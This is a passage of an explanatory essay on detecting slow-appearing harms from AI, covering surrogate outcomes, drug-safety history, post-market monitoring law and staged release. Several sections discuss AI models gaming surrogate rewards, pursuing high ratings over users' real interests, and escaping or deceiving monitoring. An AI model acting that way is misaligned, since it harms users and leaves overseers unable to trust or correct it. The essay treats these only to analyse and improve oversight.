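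Even an accurate eight-year simulation can lead to the wrong reward if the rater sees too few runs. When she compares one simulated outcome of A with one of B, A looks better 98% of the time, although its average is below B's. RLHS trains on comparisons of this kind, so it could teach the model to choose A. About 240 runs of A would usually be enough to show the rater that its average is lower, and simulating them is easier than waiting for 240 actual uses to play out.

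A simulator can miss even a harm that is seconds away. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested world models on recordings that all ended in a collision. The models received the opening moments of each recording and the path the car had taken, but nothing about how other road users would move. They rarely predicted the crash and tended to turn the dangerous situation into a harmless one. A driving system that relied on them couldn't tell a dangerous path from a cautious one.

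Those researchers could measure the failure because they had recordings of the crashes. Developers can do the same for other known dangers by deliberately adding rare accidents to a simulation, but then they need to know how common the accidents really are. If a simulator made action A's loss occur in one run out of five, A would score −19 instead of −1. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends combining such stress tests with estimates of real-world rates. It also warns that instruments can record position, force and contact but miss delayed damage.

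Simulated people have the same weakness. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a way to correct them. One model compares a simulated conversation with the recorded one and lists the differences, then another revises the user description behind the simulation. This can fix a simulated user who is too polite or asks the wrong questions, but if the recording ends when the person closes the chat, the comparison can't show that she was lonelier two years later.

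Training on simulated users also doesn't necessarily involve hindsight. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a small assistant trained with rewards that the simulated users generated. It did better than one trained on scores from a separate judge model, but the rewards came after each turn of the conversation. A developer can train an assistant on millions of such conversations without learning anything about their later effects.

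A simulator can sometimes reveal a harm before anyone has observed it. If it had included the chemistry behind Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, and had followed the gases into the stratosphere over decades, a simulator could have shown ozone loss years before anyone measured it. A simulation that covered only how well CFCs cooled a refrigerator, or whether they poisoned its owner, would have given excellent results and missed the ozone loss.

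Knowledge of how people change is much less complete. In 2021, a simulator built from existing colonoscopy trials would have shown doctors finding more growths with AI. It would have had little basis for predicting that doctors would find fewer growths when working without AI, as the Polish study later found. A simulator built today could include that decline, but its builders would still have to guess the decline's true size and how many cancers result from it.

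## Using early measurements in place of late outcomes

The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies counted growths, which a doctor can see during the examination, because cancers would have taken years to appear. A count of growths is a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement used in place of a later outcome that matters. A surrogate is a real result, unlike a prediction or a simulation, and it is available soon enough to affect the reward. But an overseer using it has to know how it relates to the harm she cares about.

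### Prentice's condition

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the standard definition of a valid surrogate in 1989. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the late outcome, as *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the statistical methods, explains. If $W$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the late outcome, the main requirement is

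$$Y \perp W \mid S$$

In words, among people with the same $S$, knowing who had the treatment must not help predict $Y$. This holds if the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogate and no unmeasured factor influences both the surrogate and the late outcome. In colonoscopy, for example, patients whose doctors found the same number of growths must have the same cancer risk whether or not an AI helped. The condition would fail if the AI led doctors to find more harmless growths and overlook dangerous ones.

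*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* criticises this standard as very high and probably unrealistic. Most treatments have several effects, and a single measurement rarely captures them all.

### A good predictor that points the wrong way

Suppose a hospital gives its trainee doctors an AI assistant and wants to know how many will be skilled after five years. The hospital uses their scores on cases in the first month as a surrogate. Before the assistant arrived, half of all trainees scored high, and high scorers were twice as likely as low scorers to become skilled. With the assistant, 90% score high. But the assistant does some of the thinking that trainees learn from, which lowers every trainee's chance of becoming skilled by 20 percentage points.

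| | Score high | High scorers who become skilled | Low scorers who become skilled | All who become skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 50% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| With it, as the hospital predicts | 90% | 80% | 40% | 76% |
| With it, in fact | 90% | 60% | 20% | 56% |

The hospital expects a 16-point gain but gets a four-point loss. High scorers still do much better than low scorers, so checking the correlation again would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the hospital would have to take trainees with the same score and compare those who had the assistant with those who did not, five years later.

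A surrogate can also mislead when a third factor affects both the early measurement and the late outcome. People with more free time use an app more this week and are more likely to be using it next year. Notifications may raise this week's use, but they don't give anyone more free time. If the notifications also annoy people, short-term use can rise while long-term use falls. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this reversal the surrogate paradox.

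### Steadier heartbeats and more deaths

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent irregular beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients with at least six irregular beats an hour and few or no symptoms.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and monitored their hearts. A drug suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 of them, and the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped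 this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

A drug had already suppressed the beats in everyone in the comparison, so a failure to suppress them can't explain the deaths. Other early measurements would not have revealed the danger either, since non-fatal problems such as fainting and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups. Outside a trial, a doctor whose patient died suddenly would have had little reason to suspect the drug, because she had prescribed it to prevent sudden death.

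Even a 30-day trial with a placebo group would probably have been inconclusive. At a steady death rate, about six patients on the drugs and two on placebo would have died in the first month.

A treatment's failure in one group of patients doesn't discredit it for every patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts CAST's result for people who have had a heart attack, but argues that doctors have since applied that result to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

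### Selling a drug before confirming that it helps

Since 1992, the FDA, the US drug regulator, has granted *accelerated approval* to some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate, a measurement that it thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company can then sell the drug but must run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Most of these drugs now treat cancer, and the usual surrogate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

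Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2022, counting each use of a cancer drug separately. By August 2024, 102 had become regular approvals, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years, and withdrawal took a median of 3.8 years. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival for 34 of the 102 converted uses. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

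Other counts are somewhat more favorable. *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty* (Hayes, 2024) reports that 20 of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 had led to a demonstrably longer or better life after more than five years. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) counts patients instead of approvals. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, took these drugs before confirmation, and 45% of them took one that lengthens life. A drug without proof of longer survival may still provide it, since some trials are too small or too short to show it.

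The surrogate was therefore a poor guide to any one drug, but the programme may still have been worthwhile. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access added about 76,000 years of life, more than two-thirds of them from three approvals, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. When a drug shrinks tumours but doesn't help patients, they usually lose money and time and suffer side effects. A few large successes can make up for many such failures. Action A has the opposite pattern, with many small gains and a few large losses.

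Sometimes the FDA confirms one surrogate with another. According to Hayes's report on one study, none of 28 conversions between 2013 and 2020 relied on tumour response, but seven of 19 did between 2021 and 2023. The study's senior author, Edward Cliff, warned in a statement from the American Association for Cancer Research that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval.

### Who gains from a slow trial

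A company with a drug already on sale has little reason to hurry its confirmatory trial. Suppose the drug earns $300 million a year and the trial is going to fail. If the failure emerges after 5.6 years instead of 2.8, the company earns an extra $840 million. If the trial is going to succeed, the delay costs the company much less than that, because it is selling the drug anyway.

Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that the trial be under way before accelerated approval, or start within a set time afterwards. Where the FDA uses this power, a company has to commit to the trial before it can sell the drug early, instead of starting the trial once those sales are at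 risk. The reform also changed the procedure for withdrawing approval, and in February 2024 the FDA used the new procedure to withdraw approval of Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma.

It's too early to give the reform much credit. The time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2023, and nearly all of that period came before the new law. Starting trials earlier may also save less time than the two medians suggest, because companies with better drugs may be more eager to start. Drugs shown to lengthen life took 2.2 years to convert to regular approval, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Tibau and colleagues advise patients and doctors to treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning sign.

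An AI developer could do the same by releasing a model on the strength of early measurements while a longer study of its users is already running. But the study would usually finish after newer models had replaced the one being studied.

### Combining several early measurements

Several early measurements together may capture more of a treatment's effect than one alone. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines them into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method needs data from an experiment that is too recent to show late outcomes, and a set of older records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome, but not the treatment.

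The researcher first uses the older records to estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$. This estimate is the *surrogate index*:

$$\mu(S,X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S,X]$$

She then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the control group's average from the treated group's. Suppose a school programme raises maths scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra maths point is associated with $100 a year in later earnings, and each extra reading point with $150, the predicted effect is 3 × 100 + 2 × 150, or $600 a year.

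The prediction is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must compare like with like, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements, taken together, must meet Prentice's condition. They must also predict the late outcome equally well in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. A World Bank blog post gives an example where comparability could fail, in which a researcher measures a job-training programme's early effects in Guatemala but uses Mexican records to link early employment with later employment.

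Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients to a treatment or control group and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues hid the later results and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using records of 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares their predictions with a naive one that assumes the early effect on employment will last.

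| Early data used | Naive prediction | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The true effect over nine years was 6.4 percentage points. With 18 months of data, the index came very close, while the naive prediction was almost double the true effect. With three months of data, the index was much too low. Athey and colleagues could tell that 18 months was long enough because they had the nine-year result. Someone evaluating a new programme wouldn't have that result, so Athey and colleagues propose a shared library of indices that have matched late outcomes in earlier studies.

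The close match also depended on assumptions that the early data could not establish. Without Prentice's condition, the same 18 months of data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The comparability assumption failed a direct test, though the discrepancy was only about one point.

For late harm from AI, the older records are the hardest part to obtain. Hospital records could link a doctor's early performance with her skill ten years later, but only for doctors who trained without today's AI. Early performance achieved with an AI assistant's help may be a weaker predictor of later skill.

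### Clicks, clickbait and two years of waiting

Online platforms rely heavily on surrogates because they run thousands of experiments a year and can't wait for each one's late results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the experience of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. The standard problem is to use one week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change to a recommendation algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months.

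Most of the specialists thought that early gains rarely become losses later. Netflix found that across 200 experiments, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that faster testing is worth the occasional mistake.

Facebook and YouTube provide clear exceptions, where relying on the first month's results would have led to the wrong choice. Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and low-quality advertising pages for a random group of users. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. The reverse happened when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos. Viewing time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks but later rose above that of a comparison group.

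Sigerson and colleagues suspect that such reversals get more than their share of attention because they make interesting stories, but acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence. Platforms run few long experiments and usually stop testing a change that looks very good or very bad early on.

Some companies train systems on the predicted late outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a system that used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to learn which customers to target. From the second month on, the index gave about the same estimate of the treatment's effect as the actual revenue did. A system trained directly on the first six months' revenue did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice.

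The Netflix and revenue results both concern outcomes that a company already wants and can measure. A surrogate that predicts return visits perfectly may still predict users' loneliness badly.

### When training aims at the surrogate

Training changes a model in whatever way raises its reward. If the reward is a surrogate for a late outcome, training can produce behaviour that raises the surrogate in ways that were absent when researchers validated it. Drug companies also select for a surrogate when they pick compounds that shrink tumours, but measuring tumour size in a trial doesn't change a drug's chemistry.

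Sigerson and colleagues use the term "metric gaming" for raising an early measurement in a way that doesn't improve the later outcome it is meant to predict. A platform might find that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven rises, but for a reason unrelated to activity on day 60. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertisement clicks, which predict purchases well when the advertisements are informative but badly when they are clickbait. Satisfaction ratings failed in the same way when the RLHS team trained a shopping assistant on them.

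Suppose a model could adopt any of 1,000 behaviours. For 990 of them, the surrogate and the late outcome both improve by 1. The other ten raise the surrogate by 3 but worsen the late outcome by 5. An evaluator who tests 50 behaviours at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and would then find that the surrogate and the late outcome improved together in every test. Training selects the behaviours with the highest surrogate, so it would select one of the ten.

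Anderson and colleagues expect something similar when developers train chatbots to improve people's lives. Well-being changes slowly and is hard to observe, so training uses frequent signals such as engagement, and the model becomes very good at producing those signals.

Using several surrogates makes gaming harder. Clickbait attracts clicks but doesn't keep people on the seller's website, so Athey and colleagues would measure both clicks and whether people stay. A developer can also keep one measurement out of training, so that the model has no chance to learn how to pass it, and use it only to decide whether to release the model. This test can be slow and expensive because the developer needs it only once per model instead of millions of times.

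This protection weakens if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing and the developer tries 20 bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### From fast tasks to slow ones

Developers can't easily train models on tasks that take years, so they may hope that good behaviour learned on short tasks will carry over to long ones. This also relies on a surrogate, with behaviour on short tasks standing in for behaviour on long ones. Prentice's condition would require models with the same record on short tasks to behave equally well on long ones, however developers trained them.

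There are good reasons for optimism about training models for slow tasks. A developer can use millions of varied examples to teach a model to follow instructions, and a model that has learned this as a general habit wouldn't need separate training for each one. People often apply general habits in a similar way when they start work in an unfamiliar field. The developer can also gradually extend the training to slower tasks, for example by collecting thousands of past one-year plans whose results are known.

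The main difficulty is that some very different motives can produce the same behavior on fast tasks. A model that does what users want and a model that does whatever users will rate highly earn the same reward whenever users can see the result. They behave differently when users can't see it, which may be most of the time on slow tasks. If a developer initially thinks the two motives are equally likely, she should still think so after ten thousand successes on fast tasks that both motives would produce.

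Better planning doesn't resolve this. A model that predicts well both ten and a hundred minutes ahead may also predict well a thousand minutes ahead, but that ability would help it act on either motive.

Long tasks also differ in kind from short ones. Reducing reported crime over the next hundred minutes has little in common with reducing it over ten years. Because of this difference, a general habit may be more likely to carry over from short tasks to long ones than a narrow goal such as fewer crime reports. That is reassuring if the AI has learned to follow instructions, but it could instead have learned to do whatever gets a high rating, which is also a general habit.

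Running a few long tasks would provide evidence about whether a model seeks high ratings or does what users want, which argument alone cannot settle. Suppose a model that seeks high ratings would be caught misbehaving in 10% of one-year tasks, and a model that does what users want in none. If the developer ran 40 of these tasks in parallel and found no misbehaviour, the odds that the model does what users want would rise from even to about 68 to 1. Sigerson and colleagues also think that even a few long experiments are immensely valuable for checking a surrogate.

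Those 40 tasks would still take a year, and by then the developer would have replaced the model twice. To apply the result to the current model, she would have to make the comparability assumption again, this time that behaviour on fast tasks predicts behaviour on slow ones as well as it did for the old model. A harm that takes eight years to appear would also not show up in any of the 40 tasks.

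## Monitoring after approval and keeping the decision reversible

After release, a model is used by more people and for longer than in any trial its developer could run beforehand. Drug regulators rely on this kind of wider use to find side effects that appear only after years or in patients whom earlier trials left out, and how much they learn depends on how they monitor it.

### Voluntary reports and searches of health records

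The oldest method is the voluntary report. A doctor or patient who suspects that a drug caused an illness tells the manufacturer or a national centre, where analysts look for combinations of drug and illness that are reported unusually often. Voluntary reporting costs little, covers every drug on sale and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for.

Doctors report only a small share of the adverse drug reactions they see. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that found under-reporting as high as 94%. Reporting rates vary widely even for severe reactions. Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin detach, over six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them, whereas staff at one Australian centre reported 72% of severe skin reactions. An analyst therefore can't multiply the reports by a fixed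 number to get the true total. As *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* points out, the extent of under-reporting is unknown and may differ from drug to drug.

A doctor also has to suspect that a drug caused a harm before she can report it. She probably won't if a 70-year-old patient has a heart attack, or if the drug was prescribed ten years ago. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, voluntary reporting can't detect delayed harms and is poor at detecting common ones. It would probably miss loneliness after years of chatbot use, which would be both delayed and common.

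Analysts can avoid this problem by searching health records, which doctors keep whether or not they suspect anything. The analysts count the heart attacks among people taking a drug, estimate how many to expect from the rate among similar people who aren't taking it, and flag the drug if the ratio of actual to expected heart attacks is high enough.

### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows how long a regulator can take even when the harm comes quickly. The FDA approved it for arthritis in May 1999. It appealed because it damaged the stomach less than older drugs, and its maker, Merck, tested this in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut injuries as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. They also had about five times as many heart attacks, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory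 drugs*.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that the trial's investigators suggested the second explanation. To account for the whole difference between the groups, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, a far larger effect than aspirin's. In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible harm to the heart. Scientists urged the agency to demand further safety tests, but it required only precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*.

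The answer came from APPROVe, a trial that was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel and that did have a placebo group. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 of those on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. By then more than 80 million people had taken it, but their use of the drug had provided less clear evidence on the question than the trial's comparison with about 1,300 patients on placebo.

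*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events* puts the excess in the APPROVe trial at 16 heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients, which could mean 1.3 million worldwide. The worldwide figure is probably too high, because it assumes that all 80 million users ran the same risk as people who took the drug regularly in a long trial, but even a tenth of it would be 130,000 heart attacks or strokes.

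A search of health records could have flagged Vioxx's heart attack risk four years before the drug was withdrawn. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* tested this retrospectively in a network of European databases. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks among Vioxx users were 4.5 times as frequent as expected, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.7. The researchers' threshold for a warning was 2.

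The researchers had an easier task because they knew which drug and which illness to look for. A regulator screening 10,000 combinations of drug and illness in 2000, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, would have had to sort through about 500 false alarms. Doctors may also have given the new drug to older or sicker patients. Still, the signal matched VIGOR's, and the two together were a good reason to start a placebo-controlled trial in 2001.

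Latency explains little of this delay, since the heart attacks began within months. Most of it went on attribution and on deciding to act.

### No harm among 3,000 users

A developer who has seen no harm at all can still put an upper limit on the risk. If each user independently has a chance $p$ of being harmed, the chance that $n$ users all escape is $(1-p)^n$. The largest risk that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

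$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, if 3,000 people use a product and none is harmed, the risk is probably below 1 in 1,000. That would still allow up to 1,000 injuries among a million users.

The rule assumes that the developer would have heard about every injury. If she hears about only 6% of them, 3,000 users without a report provide about as much evidence as 180 whom she has watched closely, and the limit rises to 1 in 60.

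It also assumes that the harm has had time to appear. If a harm takes at least five years to appear, one year of monitoring will find none, even if the product eventually injures everybody.

Fast growth can hide this problem. If a product has 2,000 users at the end of its first year and the number doubles every year, it has 64,000 at the end of its sixth. Only the first 2,000 have used it for five years, so the correct limit on the risk is 3 divided by 2,000, or about 1 in 670. A developer who divided 3 by 64,000 instead would wrongly conclude that the risk is below 1 in 21,000. No one has used ChatGPT for five years yet.

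### What AI law requires

The European Union's AI Act goes further than voluntary reports. It places most duties on the "provider", roughly the developer, and some on the "deployer", an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The Act's original text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024), requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants and many that work inside medical devices.

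The Act lets providers choose much of what they measure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment of July 2026, removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

Providers must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Providers must also keep technical documentation, which describes how they built and tested the system, for ten years after its release, according to the text of Article 18 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

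Few of these duties bind anyone yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Sources disagree on whether it also postponed monitoring and incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists both duties as starting in August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reporting. The amendment postpones the sections that classify systems as high-risk, but not the chapter on monitoring. The later dates are probably right in practice, because a duty to monitor high-risk systems can't apply until some systems are classified as high-risk.

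Systems already on sale by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption is unfortunate for the study of late harm, because systems that stay the same for years are the easiest to follow.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these incidents narrowly. One kind is harm from a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model's escape from control.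 Others include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. If AI slowly made doctors worse at finding cancers, that would fit none of these categories, even if many patients died.

### When the clock starts

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning system. The deadlines are short, as the table shows. The European deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, and CounselStack provides the text of the Californian law.

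| Law | Incident | Deadline | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| EU AI Act | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Developer discovers it |
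| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that it happened |
| Both states | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers the risk |

Every reporting deadline is counted from when somebody knows, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. If a harm takes eight years to appear and another three to be noticed, a developer can report it in year eleven and still meet every deadline.

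A small case from 2026 shows how much time can pass before anyone reports even a simple mistake. On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

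The tip had gone to spam and was far too minor to count as a critical safety incident. If one of the deadlines had applied, it would have started on the day Anthropic discovered the tip, weeks after the model sent it. The case was also very easy to investigate, because the model finished the action at once, the police website received the tip in writing, and only one company's model was involved.

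A company can't report a harm it doesn't know about, but a reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of a harm gives it some reason not to look. The deadline therefore works properly only alongside a duty to search for harm. The EU's monitoring rule imposes such a duty, though a provider could meet it by checking accuracy every month without ever investigating what happened to users five years later.

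Enforcement has a time limit too. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some of these systems, generally loses its power to fine a company five years after an infringement ends. If a provider neglected its monitoring in 2028 and corrected this in 2029, the power would lapse in 2034. Harm caused in 2028 that took eight years to appear would emerge two years after that.

### Records, versions and people left unexposed

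Action A's first losses appear in year eight. A developer who keeps logs for six months will by then have records going back only to the middle of year seven. The actions in those records won't cause losses until year fifteen at the earliest, and the logs of every action that has already caused a loss will be gone. The ten-year documentation would still show how the developer built the model, but not what the model did or to whom.

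Records have to last as long as a harm takes to appear, plus the time it takes to notice and trace it. For mesothelioma, that would have been more than half a century. Investigators rarely need full logs, which are expensive to store and contain people's private conversations. Data protection law can also override the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs. A short entry with the date, the model version, the kind of action and a protected way to find the person again would usually be enough. A small random sample of complete logs, kept with users' consent, could help with harms whose relevant details nobody knew to record.

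The AI Office can order a company to preserve documents the Office needs for an investigation. This helps once someone suspects a harm, but an order issued in year eight can't recover logs the company deleted in year one.

The entry needs to include the model version because an average over many versions can conceal one bad one. Suppose one of sixteen equally popular versions raises the rate of a common injury by 2 percentage points and the others have no effect. Among all users, the rise is only an eighth of a point. The number of people a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so detecting the smaller rise takes 256 times as many exposed people. A study of the bad version alone can use only one user in sixteen, so a study that can't tell the versions apart needs about 16 times as many users altogether.

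Developers should also keep retired models. In year eight, an investigator could then give the old model the old request and see how often it takes action A. Under a similar rule in Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect the search for causes. That rule applies only after a serious incident, when the model may no longer exist.

The last requirement is a comparison group of people who haven't used the system. This group matters most for harms that are common even without the system. If 33% of people are lonely and a chatbot raises this to 34% among its users, a study needs about 35,000 users and 35,000 comparable non-users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

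Withholding a useful tool for eight years to keep a comparison group may be hard to justify. An easier option is to introduce it in a random order. If three groups of hospitals start using the tool a year apart, a harm that takes five years to appear should show up in the same order, also a year apart. A change with some other cause, such as a new screening guideline, would probably reach all three groups at once. Hospitals adopt new tools gradually anyway, so the main added requirement is letting chance decide who goes first. The evidence is weaker than a permanent comparison group would provide, because latency varies from person to person and blurs the one-year gaps.

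### What waiting is worth

Good monitoring can stop a harmful practice but can't prevent the losses already on their way, and this affects the original decision to release. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody can restore afterwards and whose value will become clearer with time. They showed that even someone indifferent to risk should be more reluctant to develop than a simple comparison of expected benefits and costs suggests, because developing now gives up the chance to use what is learned later. The value of keeping that chance is called *option value*.

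In a two-period example, a developer can release a model fully, which earns 10 in each period but carries a 30% chance of a loss of 60. Withdrawing the model after release won't prevent the loss. Releasing now has an expected value of 10 + 10 − 0.3 × 60 = 2, so a regulator who asked only whether benefits exceed costs would approve.

If she can find out during the first period whether the model is harmful, she could wait, earning nothing in that period, and then release the model only if it is safe. This is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7.

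| Choice | If safe (70%) | If harmful (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | −40 | 2 |
| Wait, then release if safe | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Release now, if withdrawal could prevent the loss | 20 | 10 | 17 |

The last row shows how much irreversibility lowers the value of the decision. If she could prevent the loss by withdrawing the model after one period, she should release it at once, and the decision would be worth 15 more. Making a release easier to undo can therefore be a better use of resources than a longer study.

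Waiting isn't always right. With these gains and losses, the developer should release at once if the chance of harm is below 20%. Under the simple comparison, she should release at anything below 33%, so the two rules disagree only between 20% and 33%. If the product were more useful, with a gain of more than about 14 per period instead of 10, releasing at once would be better even at a 30% risk. Waiting harms the people who would have benefited, and for a cancer drug that lengthens life this harm can be very great.

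The argument for waiting also depends on how informative the study is. If it detects only two-thirds of harmful models, waiting is worth 2, the same as releasing now. If the harm takes eight years to appear and the developer waits one, she may learn nothing and lose a year's benefit.

### Answers that come only from use

Some questions can't be answered before release, however long the developer waits. Nobody would have discovered the fall in Polish doctors' detection rates by studying the AI in a laboratory, because the change was in the doctors. In the example, if the question is of this kind, waiting would leave the developer with the same 30% risk and one less period in which to earn. She would do better to release now, for an expected value of 2.

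The usual reply to this objection is *staged release*, in which the developer gives the model to a small group first and expands only if the results are good. If a tenth of the users receive it in the first period, she earns 1 and risks a loss of 6. If it proves safe, she earns another 10 in the second period. If it doesn't, she stops. The expected value is 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × (1 − 6) = 6.2, nearly as high as if she could wait to learn whether the model is safe without losing anything by waiting.

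This works only if the loss is proportional to the number of users. Once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. If a release to a tenth of users carried the whole loss of 60, its expected value would be 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × (1 − 60) = −10.

In the example, a smaller first stage is always better as long as it is still large enough to detect the harm. By the rule of three, to rule out a rare injury that strikes 1 user in 1,000, the developer must follow at least 3,000 people for longer than the latency. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 began with a small version of the language model in February and ended with the largest in November. Nine months was a reasonable time to look for misuse such as spam or fake news, but it was too short to reveal a harm with a five-year latency.

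When the latency is too long to wait out, slower growth still limits the damage. If two products each start with 1,000 users and cause their first visible injuries after eight years, one that doubles its users every year accumulates 255,000 user-years in that time, while one that grows by 20% a year accumulates about 16,500. If every user-year carries the same risk, the slower-growing product has about one-fifteenth as many injuries still to come. It also provides one-fifteenth of the benefit, so a limit on growth makes sense mainly when the possible loss is much larger than the gain, as it is for action A.

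### Restricting what lasts

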